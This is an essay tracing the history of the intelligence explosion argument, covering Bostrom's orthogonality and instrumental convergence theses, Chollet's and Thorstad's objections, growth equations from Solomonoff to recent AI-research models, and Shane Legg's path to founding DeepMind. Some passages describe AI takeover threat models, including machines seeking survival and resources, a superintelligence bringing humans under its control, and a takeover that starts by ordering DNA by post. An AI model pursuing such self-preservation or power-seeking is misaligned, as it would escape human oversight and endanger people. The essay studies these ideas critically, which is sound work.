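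The "decisive strategic advantage" did more to change the argument. Bostrom thought that going from human-level AI to superintelligence would probably take between minutes and a few years, based on comparing the effort going into improvement with the difficulty of improving. At that speed, the first project to succeed could pull so far ahead that nobody could catch up. It could then form a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. Good had never said that one machine would end up in charge. Bostrom acknowledges that if the transition took decades, rivals would have time to compete and everyone else to react.

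That leaves the question of what goals such a machine would have. Bostrom's "orthogonality thesis" is that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. His "instrumental convergence thesis" is that most such machines would still seek things like survival and resources. The orthogonality thesis contradicts Yudkowsky's certainty in the 1990s that superintelligences would be ethical. But because it is only a claim about what is possible, it removes a reason to expect a good outcome without showing that a bad one is likely. The danger depends on how well people can choose a machine's goals.

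KIT's *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"* outlines the book's central argument, setting these two theses about goals beside the claim that a superintelligence could bring any resources on Earth, including humans, under its control. Only the last claim relies on speed, so someone who rejects the intelligence explosion can still worry about a machine's goals, but has less reason to think that one machine could impose them on the world.

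### Bostrom's debts and what later papers made of them

Bostrom had taken part in the discussions that produced many of these ideas, and in *Superintelligence* he credits Yudkowsky with some of them. One is "coherent extrapolated volition", a proposal that an AI should do what humanity would want if people knew more and thought more clearly. The Institute had published this on the web in 2004. Another is a scenario in which an AI begins its takeover by ordering DNA by post.

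The publisher's description uses "seed Artificial Intelligence" without attributing the term to anyone. In *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), which the Institute published under its new name, MIRI, Yudkowsky says he coined "seed AI" in 1998. That matches the date of his announcement in the Extropians archive.

Chalmers gave generous credit to writers outside universities. He says others had discussed his main themes many times, and he refers readers to the Institute's *Creating Friendly AI* for a far more extensive treatment of how to design safe goals. He also cites Yudkowsky's "Staring into the Singularity" but mistakenly gives its title as "Staring at the Singularity", so any later paper that repeats the error probably took the reference from him.

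Later authors assign credit differently. Armstrong's *General Purpose Intelligence*, a paper from Bostrom's institute, says that Bostrom "formalised" the orthogonality thesis, which allows for earlier versions. Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) cites Bostrom for both theses about goals but attributes the full argument for catastrophe to Bostrom and Yudkowsky. It also cites Yudkowsky's early web essays. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) mentions both men as early theorists.

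*Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) comes closest to replacing the web sources with the book. It credits the whole chain of reasoning to Good and Bostrom, then describes a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares as based on it, so Yudkowsky appears only as a follower of an argument he helped to build. El Louadi also writes that Good's machine would redesign itself, which is closer to Yudkowsky's idea of seed AI, so the paper attributes that idea to Good.

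Four papers are far too few to show how often this happens, and three of them give either a fuller or a careful account. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who had moved in Extropian circles, easily saw the connection. His paper *Superintelligence* (2015) reviewed Bostrom's book together with Yudkowsky's *From AI to Zombies*, a collection of blog posts.

### Chollet's objection: intelligence needs a setting

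François Chollet, who created the neural-network software Keras, published the best-known attack on the argument in November 2017. Yudkowsky's reply gives the essay's title as "The impossibility of intelligence explosion", but Chollet's website now lists it under a weaker title, "The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion". Although the argument had been in journals for seven years, the replies appeared on blogs. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson dismissed the essay on his blog. Boaz Barak (2017) found the essay through Aaronson and responded within two weeks of its publication with *On the impossiblity of intelligence explosion*.

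Chollet denied that general intelligence exists, citing the "no free lunch" theorem, which shows that no problem-solving method beats chance when averaged over all possible problems. His objection threatens the scale on which AI, AI+ and AI++ are supposed to lie. Yudkowsky replied that most possible problems have no patterns, whereas the real world is full of them. He compared ways of predicting a biased coin. A rule that always gives heads a 73% chance works for a coin with that bias, while a rule that learns from past tosses soon does nearly as well on that coin and much better on others. A person can also spot a repeating sequence that the learning rule would miss. These methods are increasingly general in a world like ours, which is enough for the intelligence explosion argument.

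Chollet mainly argued that a mind's abilities depend on its surroundings. A human brain in an octopus's body might not survive, children who grow up without human company never acquire language, and people with exceptionally high IQs do not take over the world. He concluded that a better brain alone would achieve little. This is an objection to the proportionality thesis, and so to the third premise. Yudkowsky answered that all human brains are nearly the same, so we can learn little from the differences between people about what a much better mind could do. He added that chimpanzees also live in an environment, and that this did not stop humans from becoming far more capable than chimpanzees.

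The comparison with chimpanzees is less decisive than it looks. People 10,000 years ago had much the same brains as people today but very little of the power that humans later gained through accumulated culture. Chollet could cite this as support. Yudkowsky had a better answer in AlphaGo Zero, which had surpassed accumulated human knowledge of Go without using it, though Go has fixed rules and a clear winner.

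Language models support part of Chollet's case and part of Yudkowsky's. They depend on human writing, as Chollet would expect. But Yudkowsky had asked, "It can't eat the Internet?", and a single system can now absorb far more of what civilisation has produced than any person could. Machines' dependence on human culture has not kept them at the level of the individuals who created it.

Chollet's own tests support this. His ARC puzzles measure how well a system adapts to unfamiliar problems. When The Decoder reported on his new laboratory, Ndea, large models such as GPT-4.5 still did far worse on them than people. Newer systems can solve the first version, ARC-AGI-1. In a 2025 remark quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, Chollet called it the most basic test of its kind and wrote that failing it meant a near-total inability to adapt. AI can therefore adapt to some new problems without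 a body or a childhood, though solving puzzles is not the same as improving AI.

Chollet's remaining objection was that when one part of a system improves quickly, another part holds it back. He argued that science already improves itself, since each discovery helps with the next, yet it progresses at a steady pace while its resources grow exponentially. Yudkowsky pointed out that the world economy has such bottlenecks too and still grows exponentially. He broadly accepted what Chollet said about recent science but blamed human bureaucracy, which he did not expect to hamper a single machine. Economic growth shows that bottlenecks need not stop progress, but at a few per cent a year it is a poor model for an explosion. Thorstad's argument also shows that bureaucracy is not the only possible cause of the slowdown in science.

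### Thorstad's objection: the evidence for growth is too weak

The philosopher David Thorstad grants that general intelligence exists and that machines may approach the human level. He disputes the third premise, particularly its assumption that growth would continue for long enough. He compares research to fishing in a pond where the easy fish are caught first. After adjusting for inflation, a billion dollars of research produced more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s but less than one by the 2000s. Between 1971 and 2014, the research effort needed to keep computer chips improving at their usual rate rose eighteenfold. Thorstad argues that this difficulty lies in the problems themselves, so replacing human researchers with machines will not remove it.

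He also gives a simple calculation about bottlenecks. If nine-tenths of a process becomes almost instantaneous and the rest stays as slow as before, the whole process runs only ten times faster. AI research requires factories, electricity and chips as well as ideas.

Thorstad thinks that claims this extraordinary need a great deal of support, and he finds very little in Chalmers. The comparison between Turing and an average person is a single observation from the early days of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. It also depends on Turing's advantage in design ability being small, though his achievements suggest it was large. Thorstad also argues that several of the improvements Bostrom describes, such as faster hardware and larger collections of training text, are plausible but would not add up to an explosion. In his most explosive case, Bostrom assumes that machines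 had been doubling in capability every 18 months with roughly constant effort, but the history of chips shows that the effort rose steeply.

These criticisms show that the third premise lacked support when Chalmers and Bostrom wrote, but not that it is false. Thorstad also requires faster growth than Chalmers did. He calculates that intelligence doubling every two years would take twenty years to grow a thousandfold, and considers this too slow for an explosion, but twenty years is well within what Chalmers meant by "soon after". Thorstad's objection is stronger against Bostrom, who needed the change to be fast enough for one project to win.

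One of Thorstad's measurements is also weaker than it seems. He reports that exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear gains in tasks such as chess, measured in Elo ratings. But Elo is a logarithmic scale. Every extra 400 points multiplies a player's odds of winning by ten, so linear growth in rating is exponential growth in the odds. Chalmers had warned that whether intelligence explodes can depend on the scale used to measure it, and there is no scale that both sides must accept.

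Kirk-Giannini and Davidson reply most directly to Thorstad in *Rebooting the singularity* (2025). They separate a strong version of the hypothesis from a weak one, which is easier to defend and, they argue, nearly as worrying for safety. Thorstad's own calculation about bottlenecks illustrates why, since a tenfold speed-up would fit ten years of AI research into one even though it isn't an explosion.

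Kirk-Giannini and Davidson also argue that automation can increase the number of researchers faster than ideas become harder to find. In an online discussion of the paper, one of them imagined copying a talented researcher named Ava. A company that keeps hiring people eventually has to take weaker ones, but every copy would be as good as Ava. A critic replied that a company staffed entirely by Avas would have all her blind spots, and that science advances through disagreement. Copies could probably learn different specialities, so this problem would reduce the benefit of copying but not eliminate it.

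*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) adds a second source of growth, in which higher economic output pays for more research. In the paper's simulation, fully automating software research and 5% of the work in other sectors leads to a singularity within six years. Bottlenecks do not prevent this if automation spreads quickly enough. The model shows how growth could accelerate despite the diminishing returns that Thorstad stresses, but whether it would do so in practice depends on numbers that nobody has yet been able to measure under full automation.

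Recent progress has weakened some of the evidence against the third premise. El Louadi wrote in November 2025 that people had made every major advance in AI design, and that gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, were shrinking each year despite rising spending. AI now does a growing share of the leading laboratories' research, and gains on any exam must shrink as scores approach 100%. But progress still depends on rapidly growing supplies of chips and money, as Thorstad would expect. AI research that speeds up with human help and larger budgets is not yet the self-sustaining process that Good described.

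Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. The interviewees accepted that AI could come to improve itself recursively, but those at universities were more sceptical of explosive growth than those at the leading companies. The company researchers know more about the newest systems and have more incentive to believe in them. The sample may lean towards people who take the idea seriously, because 157 of the 182 researchers invited did not take part.

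## The equations of self-improvement, forgotten and rebuilt

Much of the mathematics in the economic models that entered the intelligence explosion debate in 2025 and 2026 is forty years old. Ray Solomonoff, an American pioneer of the theory of machine learning, published equations in 1985 for AI that speeds up the improvement of computers. Hans Moravec, whose hardware curves Vinge had relied on, wrote similar equations in 1999 and 2003. Ord calls this earlier literature little known and points out that recent models use the same approach.

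### One equation, three kinds of growth

Most of these models can be reduced to one equation, dA/dt = kA^r, where A measures what AI can do, dA/dt is how fast A grows, and k sets the overall pace. The exponent r matters most, because it determines how much each gain speeds up the next. An AI that is twice as capable improves twice as fast if r is 1, and about 2.8 times as fast if r is 1.5.

Suppose A starts at 1, k is 1 and time is in years. When r is 1, growth is exponential and A = e^t. When r is 1.5, A = (2/(2 − t))², which becomes infinite after two years.

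| Years | A when r = 0.5 | A when r = 1 | A when r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.27 | 1.28 | 1.31 |
| 1 | 2.25 | 2.72 | 4 |
| 1.5 | 3.06 | 4.48 | 16 |
| 1.9 | 3.80 | 6.69 | 400 |
| 1.99 | 3.98 | 7.32 | 40,000 |

The three curves are almost identical after three months, so early measurements would be little help in distinguishing them. Any r above 1 eventually leads to infinity, after ten years with r = 1.1 and a hundred with r = 1.01. Real machines will presumably hit some limit first, so the equation must stop being accurate before then.

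### Solomonoff's "infinity point"

Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, listed six future milestones for AI. One was a machine that could usefully work on improving itself, and the last was a machine with many times the capacity of the whole computer science community. To estimate how long the last stage would take, he used two equations:

- dc/dt = Rx
- d(ln x)/dt = 0.173c

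Here c is the size of the computer science community, counting both people and machines, and it starts at 1. x is the computing power that a dollar buys, and R is the rate of spending on AI. Money buys machines that join the community, and a larger community makes the cost of computing fall at a faster percentage rate. The constant 0.173 means that the original community, working alone, would halve that cost every four years. Combining the two equations shows that c grows at a rate roughly proportional to its square, so r is in effect 2.

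An R of 1 means spending enough to buy the equivalent of the human community in one year at the starting price. In that case, Solomonoff calculated, c becomes infinite after 4.62 years. With a tenth of the spending it takes 11.11 years, and with a hundredth 21.51. (The exact solutions are about 4.5, 11.0 and 21.4 years. His small error would be useful for tracing influence, since anyone who repeated his figures would almost certainly have taken them from him.)

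Solomonoff guessed that hardware equal to a human brain cost $10 million in 1985, and that ten thousand such machines would cost $100 million by about 2025. Spending $10 million a year from then on would lead to what he called the "infinity point" around 2036. He expected the equations to break down before that, because they require computing to keep getting cheaper, and past drops in cost had depended on a series of radically new technologies. He still thought the scientific community would very likely grow at least a hundredfold in those 11 years.

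His few references include Lenat and Minsky but not Good. The paper appeared in *Human Systems Management*, a journal that few people working on AI or economic growth were likely to read.

### Moravec and the mailing list

In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, Moravec (1999) assumed that each addition to "world knowledge" W multiplies computer speed V, so that V = e^W. If humans add to knowledge at a steady rate, speed grows exponentially, as in Moore's law. If computers add to knowledge in proportion to their speed, V becomes infinite at a finite date.

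Moravec thought his first assumption was surely too optimistic, because new discoveries often make old ones obsolete. He therefore tried V = W², which would hold if the speed of each computer and the number of computers both grew in proportion to knowledge. To his surprise, the infinity remained. It disappeared when he set V = W, which gives ordinary exponential growth.

Four years later, Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, reduced all this to one equation, dx/dt = x^((n+1)/n), whose solution becomes infinite at t = n. Setting n to 2 gives the right-hand column of the table above. He also looked for the exact boundary between exponential and infinite growth. If x grows at a rate of x(1 + log x), it rises as an exponential of an exponential but stays finite at every date.

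The titles credit Vinge, but Moravec had changed the meaning of Vinge's term "singularity" from a point beyond which people cannot predict events to a date on which a number becomes infinite. Moravec's equations can therefore describe the approach to that date exactly.

Neither of Moravec's pages mentions Solomonoff, and the variables are different, so he probably worked out the equations independently. In November 1999, Finney told the Extropians list that Moravec's mathematics resembled something he himself had recently presented there. Yudkowsky's "recursive Moore's Law", which reached infinity after four years, had appeared on the same list in 1996 and may have given Finney a hint. Even so, at least three people seem to have reached the result separately within 15 years, and anyone who combines Moore's law with machines that do the engineering will find it quickly.

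Finney objected to Moravec's equations on the grounds that returns would diminish and that it would become harder to coordinate ever more computers and people. Hanson quoted both objections in a reply three days later, so at least one economist knew about the equations by then.

### The version from growth economics

Economists already had symbols for Finney's two objections. In 1995 Charles Jones proposed the equation dA/dt = δL^λA^(1−β) for the growth of technology, where A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is each researcher's productivity.

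The parameter λ (lambda), which is at most 1, accounts for duplicated work and poor coordination. If λ is 0.8, doubling the number of researchers increases their output by 74% rather than 100%. The parameter β (beta) measures how much harder new ideas become to find as technology advances. As long as β is above zero, a fixed number of researchers cannot sustain even exponential growth. In Jones's theory, growth continues because the number of researchers keeps rising.

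Recent models of AI replace the human researchers with machines. AI labour L is then computing power C times the efficiency A with which AI uses it, so L = CA. Putting this into Jones's equation gives dA/dt = δC^λA^(1+λ−β). If C is constant, this is the simple equation again, with r = 1 + λ − β.

Growth is therefore explosive only if λ is greater than β, meaning that the extra labour from each gain in efficiency outweighs the added difficulty of the next one. If λ is 0.8 and β is 0.3, r is 1.5, and each doubling of efficiency raises the growth rate by 41%. If β is 1.2 instead, r is 0.6, and each doubling lowers the growth rate by 24%. Thorstad's evidence for diminishing returns supports a high β.

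Economists call λ the "stepping on toes" effect, and Moravec wrote in 1999 that new knowledge "steps on the toes" of old knowledge. The shared phrase is poor evidence that he had read Jones, because it is a common idiom and he used it to describe obsolescence rather than duplicated work.

### Bostrom's ratio and Yudkowsky's pile

*Superintelligence*, by Bostrom, contains a looser version, in which intelligence grows at a rate equal to "optimisation power" divided by "recalcitrance". Optimisation power is the effort going into improving the system, weighted by its quality, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. If an AI supplies all the optimisation power in proportion to its own intelligence, and recalcitrance stays constant, r is 1. If recalcitrance doubles each time intelligence does, growth is only linear. If recalcitrance halves each time intelligence doubles, r is 2.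 The ratio is useful for stating a disagreement about takeoff, but it doesn't include numerical values.

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, called the same issue "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much further improvement an AI gets by using its gains to improve itself. He illustrated it with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. In a reactor, k is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. The reaction dies out if k is below 1 and grows if k is above 1. Yudkowsky described three outcomes for AI by analogy. In a "fizzle", improvements to the AI soon produce too little further improvement to sustain the process. In a "combustion", AI gradually raises the growth rate of the whole economy, a view he attributed to Hanson. An "explosion" requires a k well above 1.

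Fermi's reactor had a k of 1.0006, and its output doubled every two minutes. It grew that slowly only because about 0.6% of the neutrons came out after a delay. Yudkowsky wrote that with the same k and no delay, the output would have doubled every tenth of a second. The time each round takes can therefore matter as much as the gain from it, which became the main point of Ord's paper 13 years later.

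Yudkowsky knew of formal models of faster economic growth, but thought none of them dealt with smarter minds building still smarter ones. He quoted a 2010 survey by the Oxford researcher Anders Sandberg that found a "notable lack" of such models. He proposed that each side write down its expected returns as a curve, so that they could use history to rule some curves out.

### The estimates of 2025 and 2026

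Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, came close to what Yudkowsky had asked for. They assumed that AI can do all AI research and that the supply of chips stays fixed, so progress has to come from software, meaning better algorithms, training methods and data.

They explain the idea with a toy model in which each AI researcher writes one paper a month. The first doubling of efficiency takes two papers, after which the same chips can run two researchers instead of one. If the next doublings need 6 and then 18 papers, they take 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows down. If each doubling needs only 1.5 times as many papers as the last, the doublings take 2 months, 1.5 months, just over 1 month and so on, for a total of 8 months. Progress speeds up only if each doubling needs less than twice as many papers as the last.

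Eth and Davidson also call their main parameter r, but define it differently from Ord. It is the number of times software doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. In Jones's symbols it is λ/β, whereas Ord's r is 1 + λ − β. Both equal 1 when λ equals β, so they give the same threshold for explosive growth, but their other values are not directly comparable. If λ is 1, for example, an r of 1.4 in Eth and Davidson's sense is about 1.29 in Ord's.

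Eth and Davidson's best data came from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. For image recognition, Epoch's central estimate of r was 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. Estimates for other kinds of software ran from 0.8 for chess programs to 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. Eth and Davidson then raised the figure, perhaps by a factor of two for improvements made after a model's main training and by another factor of two for capability gains not reflected in efficiency data. This gave a best guess of 1 to 4, which they lowered to between 0.5 and 2 because a fixed supply of chips would limit experiments. They put the chance of a software intelligence explosion under these conditions at 30% to 60%.

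The final range covers both outcomes, and the adjustments are about as large as the original measurement. That measurement is also indirect, because Epoch used the number of people publishing in the field as a stand-in for research effort and measured training efficiency, while the toy model depends on how efficiently systems run. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, similarly calls the evidence for increasing returns suggestive but highly uncertain, and argues for targeted experiments.

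Progress could still be fast with an r below 1. If r were 0.7 and the first doubling took a month, the next four would take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Software would improve about thirtyfold within a year, which Eth and Davidson compare roughly to the total rate of progress in 2025, including new hardware. If r were 3 instead, the second doubling would take 19 days and the fifth less than 5.

In *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) distinguish the software loop from two others, in which AI improves chip technology or expands chip production. Solomonoff's equations were mostly about chip technology. The software loop, like Yudkowsky's seed AI, does not have to wait for new factories.

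The 2026 model by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues adds a loop through the wider economy. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) allows for several organisations. Its threshold compares the strength of the feedback with the rate at which research gets harder, much like Yudkowsky's k. If organisations share improvements, AI research as a whole can cross the threshold even when no single organisation does. That would be the kind of explosion Hanson thought more likely, in which no single project leaves the rest behind.

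### Who cited whom

Eth and Davidson cite Good, Kurzweil and Jones, but not Solomonoff, Moravec, Bostrom or Yudkowsky. Their equation came from growth economics, and Jones's work is enough to explain how they got it.

They had some contact with the older debate. They cite a study of progress in algorithms that MIRI published in 2013, the same year it published Yudkowsky's paper. They also thank Carl Shulman, who worked at the institute when Chalmers thanked him in 2010. So the question, though not the mathematics, may have reached them partly through people from Yudkowsky's circle.

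Ord credits Solomonoff and Moravec, and recommends a later version of Sandberg's survey as a guide to their work. The survey kept the equations available to anyone who looked for them. But Ord illustrates Solomonoff's idea with the same numbers as Yudkowsky's 1996 message (a first doubling in two years and infinity after four), not the ones in Solomonoff's paper. The match is probably a coincidence, since two years is the usual figure for Moore's law. Ord cites Yudkowsky only for the term "recursive self-improvement", from *Creating Friendly AI*.

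Because the older work was forgotten, at least one of its results had to be found again. Economists usually assume that growth depends on a power of A, and under that assumption anything faster than exponential growth reaches infinity in a finite time. Moravec had found exceptions in 2003, and Kurzweil had argued that year for growth in proportion to A log A, partly because he could not see how infinite knowledge could come "from a finite world". Ord found the same formula independently and says in a footnote that he learned of Kurzweil's version afterwards, which makes this one of the best-documented independent discoveries in this history.

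### How long each round takes

All the equations so far treat improvement as continuous, but real AI systems improve in steps. Somebody has to design, train and test each new model before it can help with the next. Ord shows that improving in steps changes the result.

Suppose that in each round A increases by its own square. Starting from 1, it goes to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. The continuous version of this rule reaches infinity in the time of a single round. In the stepwise version, A grows very fast but is still finite after any number of rounds. If every round takes six months, only finitely many rounds fit into any finite period, so a finite-time singularity is impossible, however large the gain per round.

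The result is different if each round takes half as long as the one before, since infinitely many rounds of 6 months, 3 months, 1.5 months and so on fit into one year. But if the rounds take 12, 6, 4 and 3 months, with the nth taking 12/n months, the total has no limit even though the rounds keep getting shorter. The first 83 rounds take about five years, and only about 12,000 fit into ten years. Ord calls the requirement that the times add up to a finite total the "Zeno condition", after the Greek philosopher's paradoxes about infinitely many steps. The other requirement is that A grows without limit as the rounds continue.

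Eth and Davidson had noticed part of this a year earlier. They calculated that if the first training run takes two months and each later run takes three-quarters as long as the one before, any number of runs would fit into eight months. They also pointed out that developers would have to use some of their efficiency gains to shorten the runs, which leaves less for improving the models.

Ord thinks training times will probably reach a minimum rather than fall to zero. If each round still improved AI by the same percentage, he says, growth would speed up while AI took over the research, settle into a much faster exponential, and finally level off as AI approached some limit. His result rules out a literal infinity, but even a steady tenfold speed-up could be dangerous.

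It also makes an explosion harder to recognise. Under the usual models, AI that improved by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after would appear to be heading for infinity. Ord shows that this pattern, if it continued, would never reach infinity. Whether growth does so depends on the whole future course of the process, so no measurement over a limited period can settle it. He suggests requiring leading laboratories to report how long each round takes them.

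### Efficiency under the name of intelligence

In most of the recent models, A measures how much work AI can do with a given amount of computing power. A machine that does the same work with half the computing power has doubled its A without becoming more intelligent, which is why Ord prefers the term "labour explosion". Solomonoff's c was also a quantity of labour, but he did not use Good's term "intelligence explosion", which is still used for the recent models.

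Ord regards such models as something of a lower bound, because an AI that can make itself more efficient could also work on becoming more intelligent. But the models may overstate what additional labour can achieve. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) points out that the standard model implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. The paper therefore separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency at the tasks it can already do.

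Solomonoff also doubted simple headcounts in 1985, but he thought they would underestimate machines. In an afterthought to his paper, he argued that two experts sharing one mind would achieve more than two working side by side. People can share only what they can put into words, while the parts of one large machine would have complete access to each other. He concluded that a machine with n times the capacity would be much more than n times as productive. In Jones's equation, that would be a λ above 1, which economists rule out for human researchers.

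Measuring intelligence directly causes other problems. Ord gives the example of the average number of tasks a system completes before making a mistake. As its success rate rises from 99% to 99.9% to 100%, that number rises from 100 to 1,000 to infinity, but the system has only become reliable at one kind of task. A widely used measure from the evaluation organisation METR, based on how long a task AI can complete, could likewise become infinite while the system still lacked creativity or the ability to keep learning.

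Thirteen years after Yudkowsky complained that nobody had modelled smarter minds building smarter minds, Ord writes that the lack of a model of an actual intelligence explosion is still an important gap. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) leaves part of this gap for future work, listing among its open problems how to model "research taste and vision", the ability to choose which problems are worth working on.

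## How the argument reached the founders of DeepMind

Shane Legg had been forecasting human-level AI for about ten years when he, Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. His contact with the argument is easier to trace than theirs because he kept a blog, gave public talks and wrote a thesis on superintelligent machines before he had a company to promote. Hassabis, a chess prodigy turned games designer who became chief executive, left fewer records, so accounts of how he came to the idea rest mostly on interviews he gave years later.

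### Legg's forecast and thesis

Legg, a New Zealander, trained in mathematics and worked as a software engineer, mostly at American AI companies, including Ben Goertzel's Webmind. During those years he read Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. He told TIME in 2023 that he had estimated at the time a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2028. He took the forecast seriously enough to go back to university in 2003 for a doctorate.

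Legg's blog supports this memory except for one detail. In December 2009 he wrote that his prediction "for the last 10 years" had been roughly human-level AI in 2025. Fernhout (2009) quoted the passage in an email of 8 December, so the wording is not a later revision. Ten years earlier was 1999, when Kurzweil's book came out. But Legg got the 2028 date from a new calculation in the 2009 post, so by 2023 he had apparently combined two forecasts.

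Kurzweil's influence on Legg is fairly well documented, although Legg was late to acknowledge Kurzweil's book. He took a narrower idea from it than Good's argument, since Kurzweil's date for human-level AI did not require machines to improve themselves. Legg may also have been interested in AI before he read the book, since he worked for AI companies.

His thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence*, owed more to Solomonoff. USI's notice of his defence in Lugano on 17 June 2008, *Machine Super Intelligence* (2008), names Marcus Hutter as his adviser and Jürgen Schmidhuber, inventor of the Gödel machine, as co-adviser. The thesis was about AIXI, Hutter's mathematical model of a perfect agent. AIXI predicts using Solomonoff's method, which considers every program that could have produced the observations so far and gives shorter programs more weight. It then chooses the actions that it expects to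 bring the most reward. No real computer can run AIXI, but it shows what the best possible agent would do.

Legg used the same mathematics to define intelligence as the ability to succeed in many different environments. An agent's intelligence is the sum of 2^(−K) × V over all computable environments, where V is the reward the agent can expect in an environment and K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes that environment. An environment that takes one more bit to describe counts half as much. Legg later told Patel, in *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, that the measure is not fully specified, because the length of a program depends on which computer it is written for, and the theory does not determine which computer to use.

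The definition gives a meaning to "more intelligent than any human" without mentioning humans. It also takes the rewards as given, so a machine could score very highly while pursuing almost any goal. In the closing pages of the thesis, Legg wrote that a superintelligent machine would have nearly absolute power, and that careful preparation might avert disaster and bring great prosperity. The danger he described comes from the machine's abilities, regardless of how it acquired them.

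### The Halloween scenario

After his thesis, Legg won the $10,000 Canadian Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence Prize and moved to a neuroscience unit at University College London, according to the announcement *Machine super intelligence* (Wood, 2009). The announcement was for a talk he was to give to British transhumanists at Birkbeck College on 31 October 2009. *ExtroBritannia* (estropico, 2009) also advertised the talk on the successor to the Extropians' mailing list.

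About fifty people came to Legg's talk. Wood (2009) described the last of its 43 slides two days later in *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020’s*. Legg assumed that by the early 2020s desktop computers would perform a quadrillion operations a second, and that researchers would have powerful learning algorithms and understand fairly well how the brain learns from reward. Many groups would then be building brain-like AI. Some would get promising results, and the owners of supercomputers a thousand times faster than a desktop would give them access. Legg expected no practical theory of "Friendly AI" to exist by then.

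In this scenario, a thousandfold jump in computing power takes the place of self-improvement in Yudkowsky's version, but the term "Friendly AI" is Yudkowsky's. The term and the prize make the link between the Institute and Legg the best documented in DeepMind's early history, because they provide dated contact, unusual wording and a reference to the Institute's research programme at the time. Carl Shulman, of the Institute, also appears as the first commenter on Legg's forecast that December, in an archived copy of *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*. Given what his thesis says about power, Legg might have seen the danger without help, but he would have been less likely to frame the problem as having a safety theory ready before the machines were.

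He disagreed with the Institute about what to do. In another 2009 post, he wrote that it seemed to trust only a single, centrally coordinated project to build a provably correct system, and he compared this to betting everything on one horse. He preferred a parent organisation that would back several promising teams, as a venture capital firm does, and drop the ones that made no progress.

### What Legg forecast, then and now

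In 2011, when DeepMind was already running, Legg answered questions about risk for Less Wrong. He called AI his "number 1 risk for this century", with an engineered pathogen a close second. He put the chance of human extinction within about a year of human-level AI at "maybe 5%, maybe 50%", and said he did not think anybody had a good estimate.

He was less committed to the idea of an intelligence explosion. He thought the people who understood the first human-level system would probably scale it up well past human ability, and that any self-improvement by the machine would come after that. It might then improve itself very quickly, or diminishing returns might make this impossible. His view differs greatly from seed AI and is fairly close to how laboratories have since worked.

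| When Legg made the forecast | What he expected |
|---|---|
| From about 1999 | Roughly human-level AI in 2025 |
| December 2009 | Most likely year 2025, average 2028, 90% range 2018 to 2036 |
| 2011 | 10% chance by 2018, 50% by 2028, 90% by 2050 |
| Late 2025 | 50% chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028, and full AGI three to six years after it |

AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a phrase Legg came up with in 2002. According to TIME, he did so independently of the physicist Mark Gubrud, who had used it in 1997. In the interview that The Decoder reported, minimal AGI means an agent that can do the cognitive tasks people typically do, while full AGI also covers exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories.

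Legg's predicted date has hardly changed in 25 years, unlike Good's, which kept getting later, and it now looks much more plausible than it did to most AI researchers when he made the prediction. He did become less certain about the latest likely date. In 2009 he gave at most a 10% chance to dates after 2036, but by 2011 he gave 10% to dates after 2050. He was also wrong about a nearer date. At the end of 2011 he expected that within eight years there would be an impressive system that had learned basic vision, hearing, movement and language. The closest match may be DeepMind's Gato, released in 2022, a single network that could play games, caption images and control a robot arm.

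### How Legg and Hassabis met

According to Sebastian Mallaby, who interviewed Hassabis at length for the biography *The Infinity Machine* (2026), Hassabis and Legg first bonded at a lecture Legg gave in 2009 on the dangers of superintelligence. In an interview with Ferriss, *Sebastian Mallaby, Biographer of Demis Hassabis*, Mallaby went further and said that the lecture "caused the foundation of DeepMind". He described a video in which Legg smiles while warning that the machines could be threatening. When someone in the audience asks for the antidote, Legg almost giggles as he repeats the question of how to stop it.

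This may well be the Halloween talk. The year and subject match, the transhumanists usually filmed their meetings, and Legg's last slide left the same question open. But Mallaby says Legg predicted superintelligence for 2030, while the slide was about the early 2020s. Wood's report also does not mention Hassabis, and TIME says only that Legg and Hassabis met in 2009 as researchers at UCL.

Both versions could be true. But if Legg and Hassabis worked at the same university on overlapping subjects, they would probably have started talking without the lecture. *What can the architecture of the brain teach us about artificial intelligence?* (Oxford Martin School, 2010) advertised a seminar that Legg gave in Oxford in March 2010, where he argued that neuroscience offered useful ideas for designing AGI. Neuroscience was also Hassabis's field, and that shared interest could have brought them together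 as easily as concern about the danger of AI. Their contact is certain, but the claim that the lecture led to DeepMind's founding depends on recollections from more than a decade later. A letter or email from 2009 supporting that claim would make it much stronger.

### The Singularity Summit and the first investors

Legg knew people who might fund such a company. In August 2010 he and Hassabis went to San Francisco for the Singularity Summit, the Institute's annual conference. Chalmers and Peter Thiel, the investor who co-founded PayPal, had both spoken at the previous year's Summit. According to the journalist Hal Hodson's article *DeepMind and Google*, Thiel said there that his biggest fear was that the singularity would take too long to arrive, because the world needed new technology to prevent economic decline.

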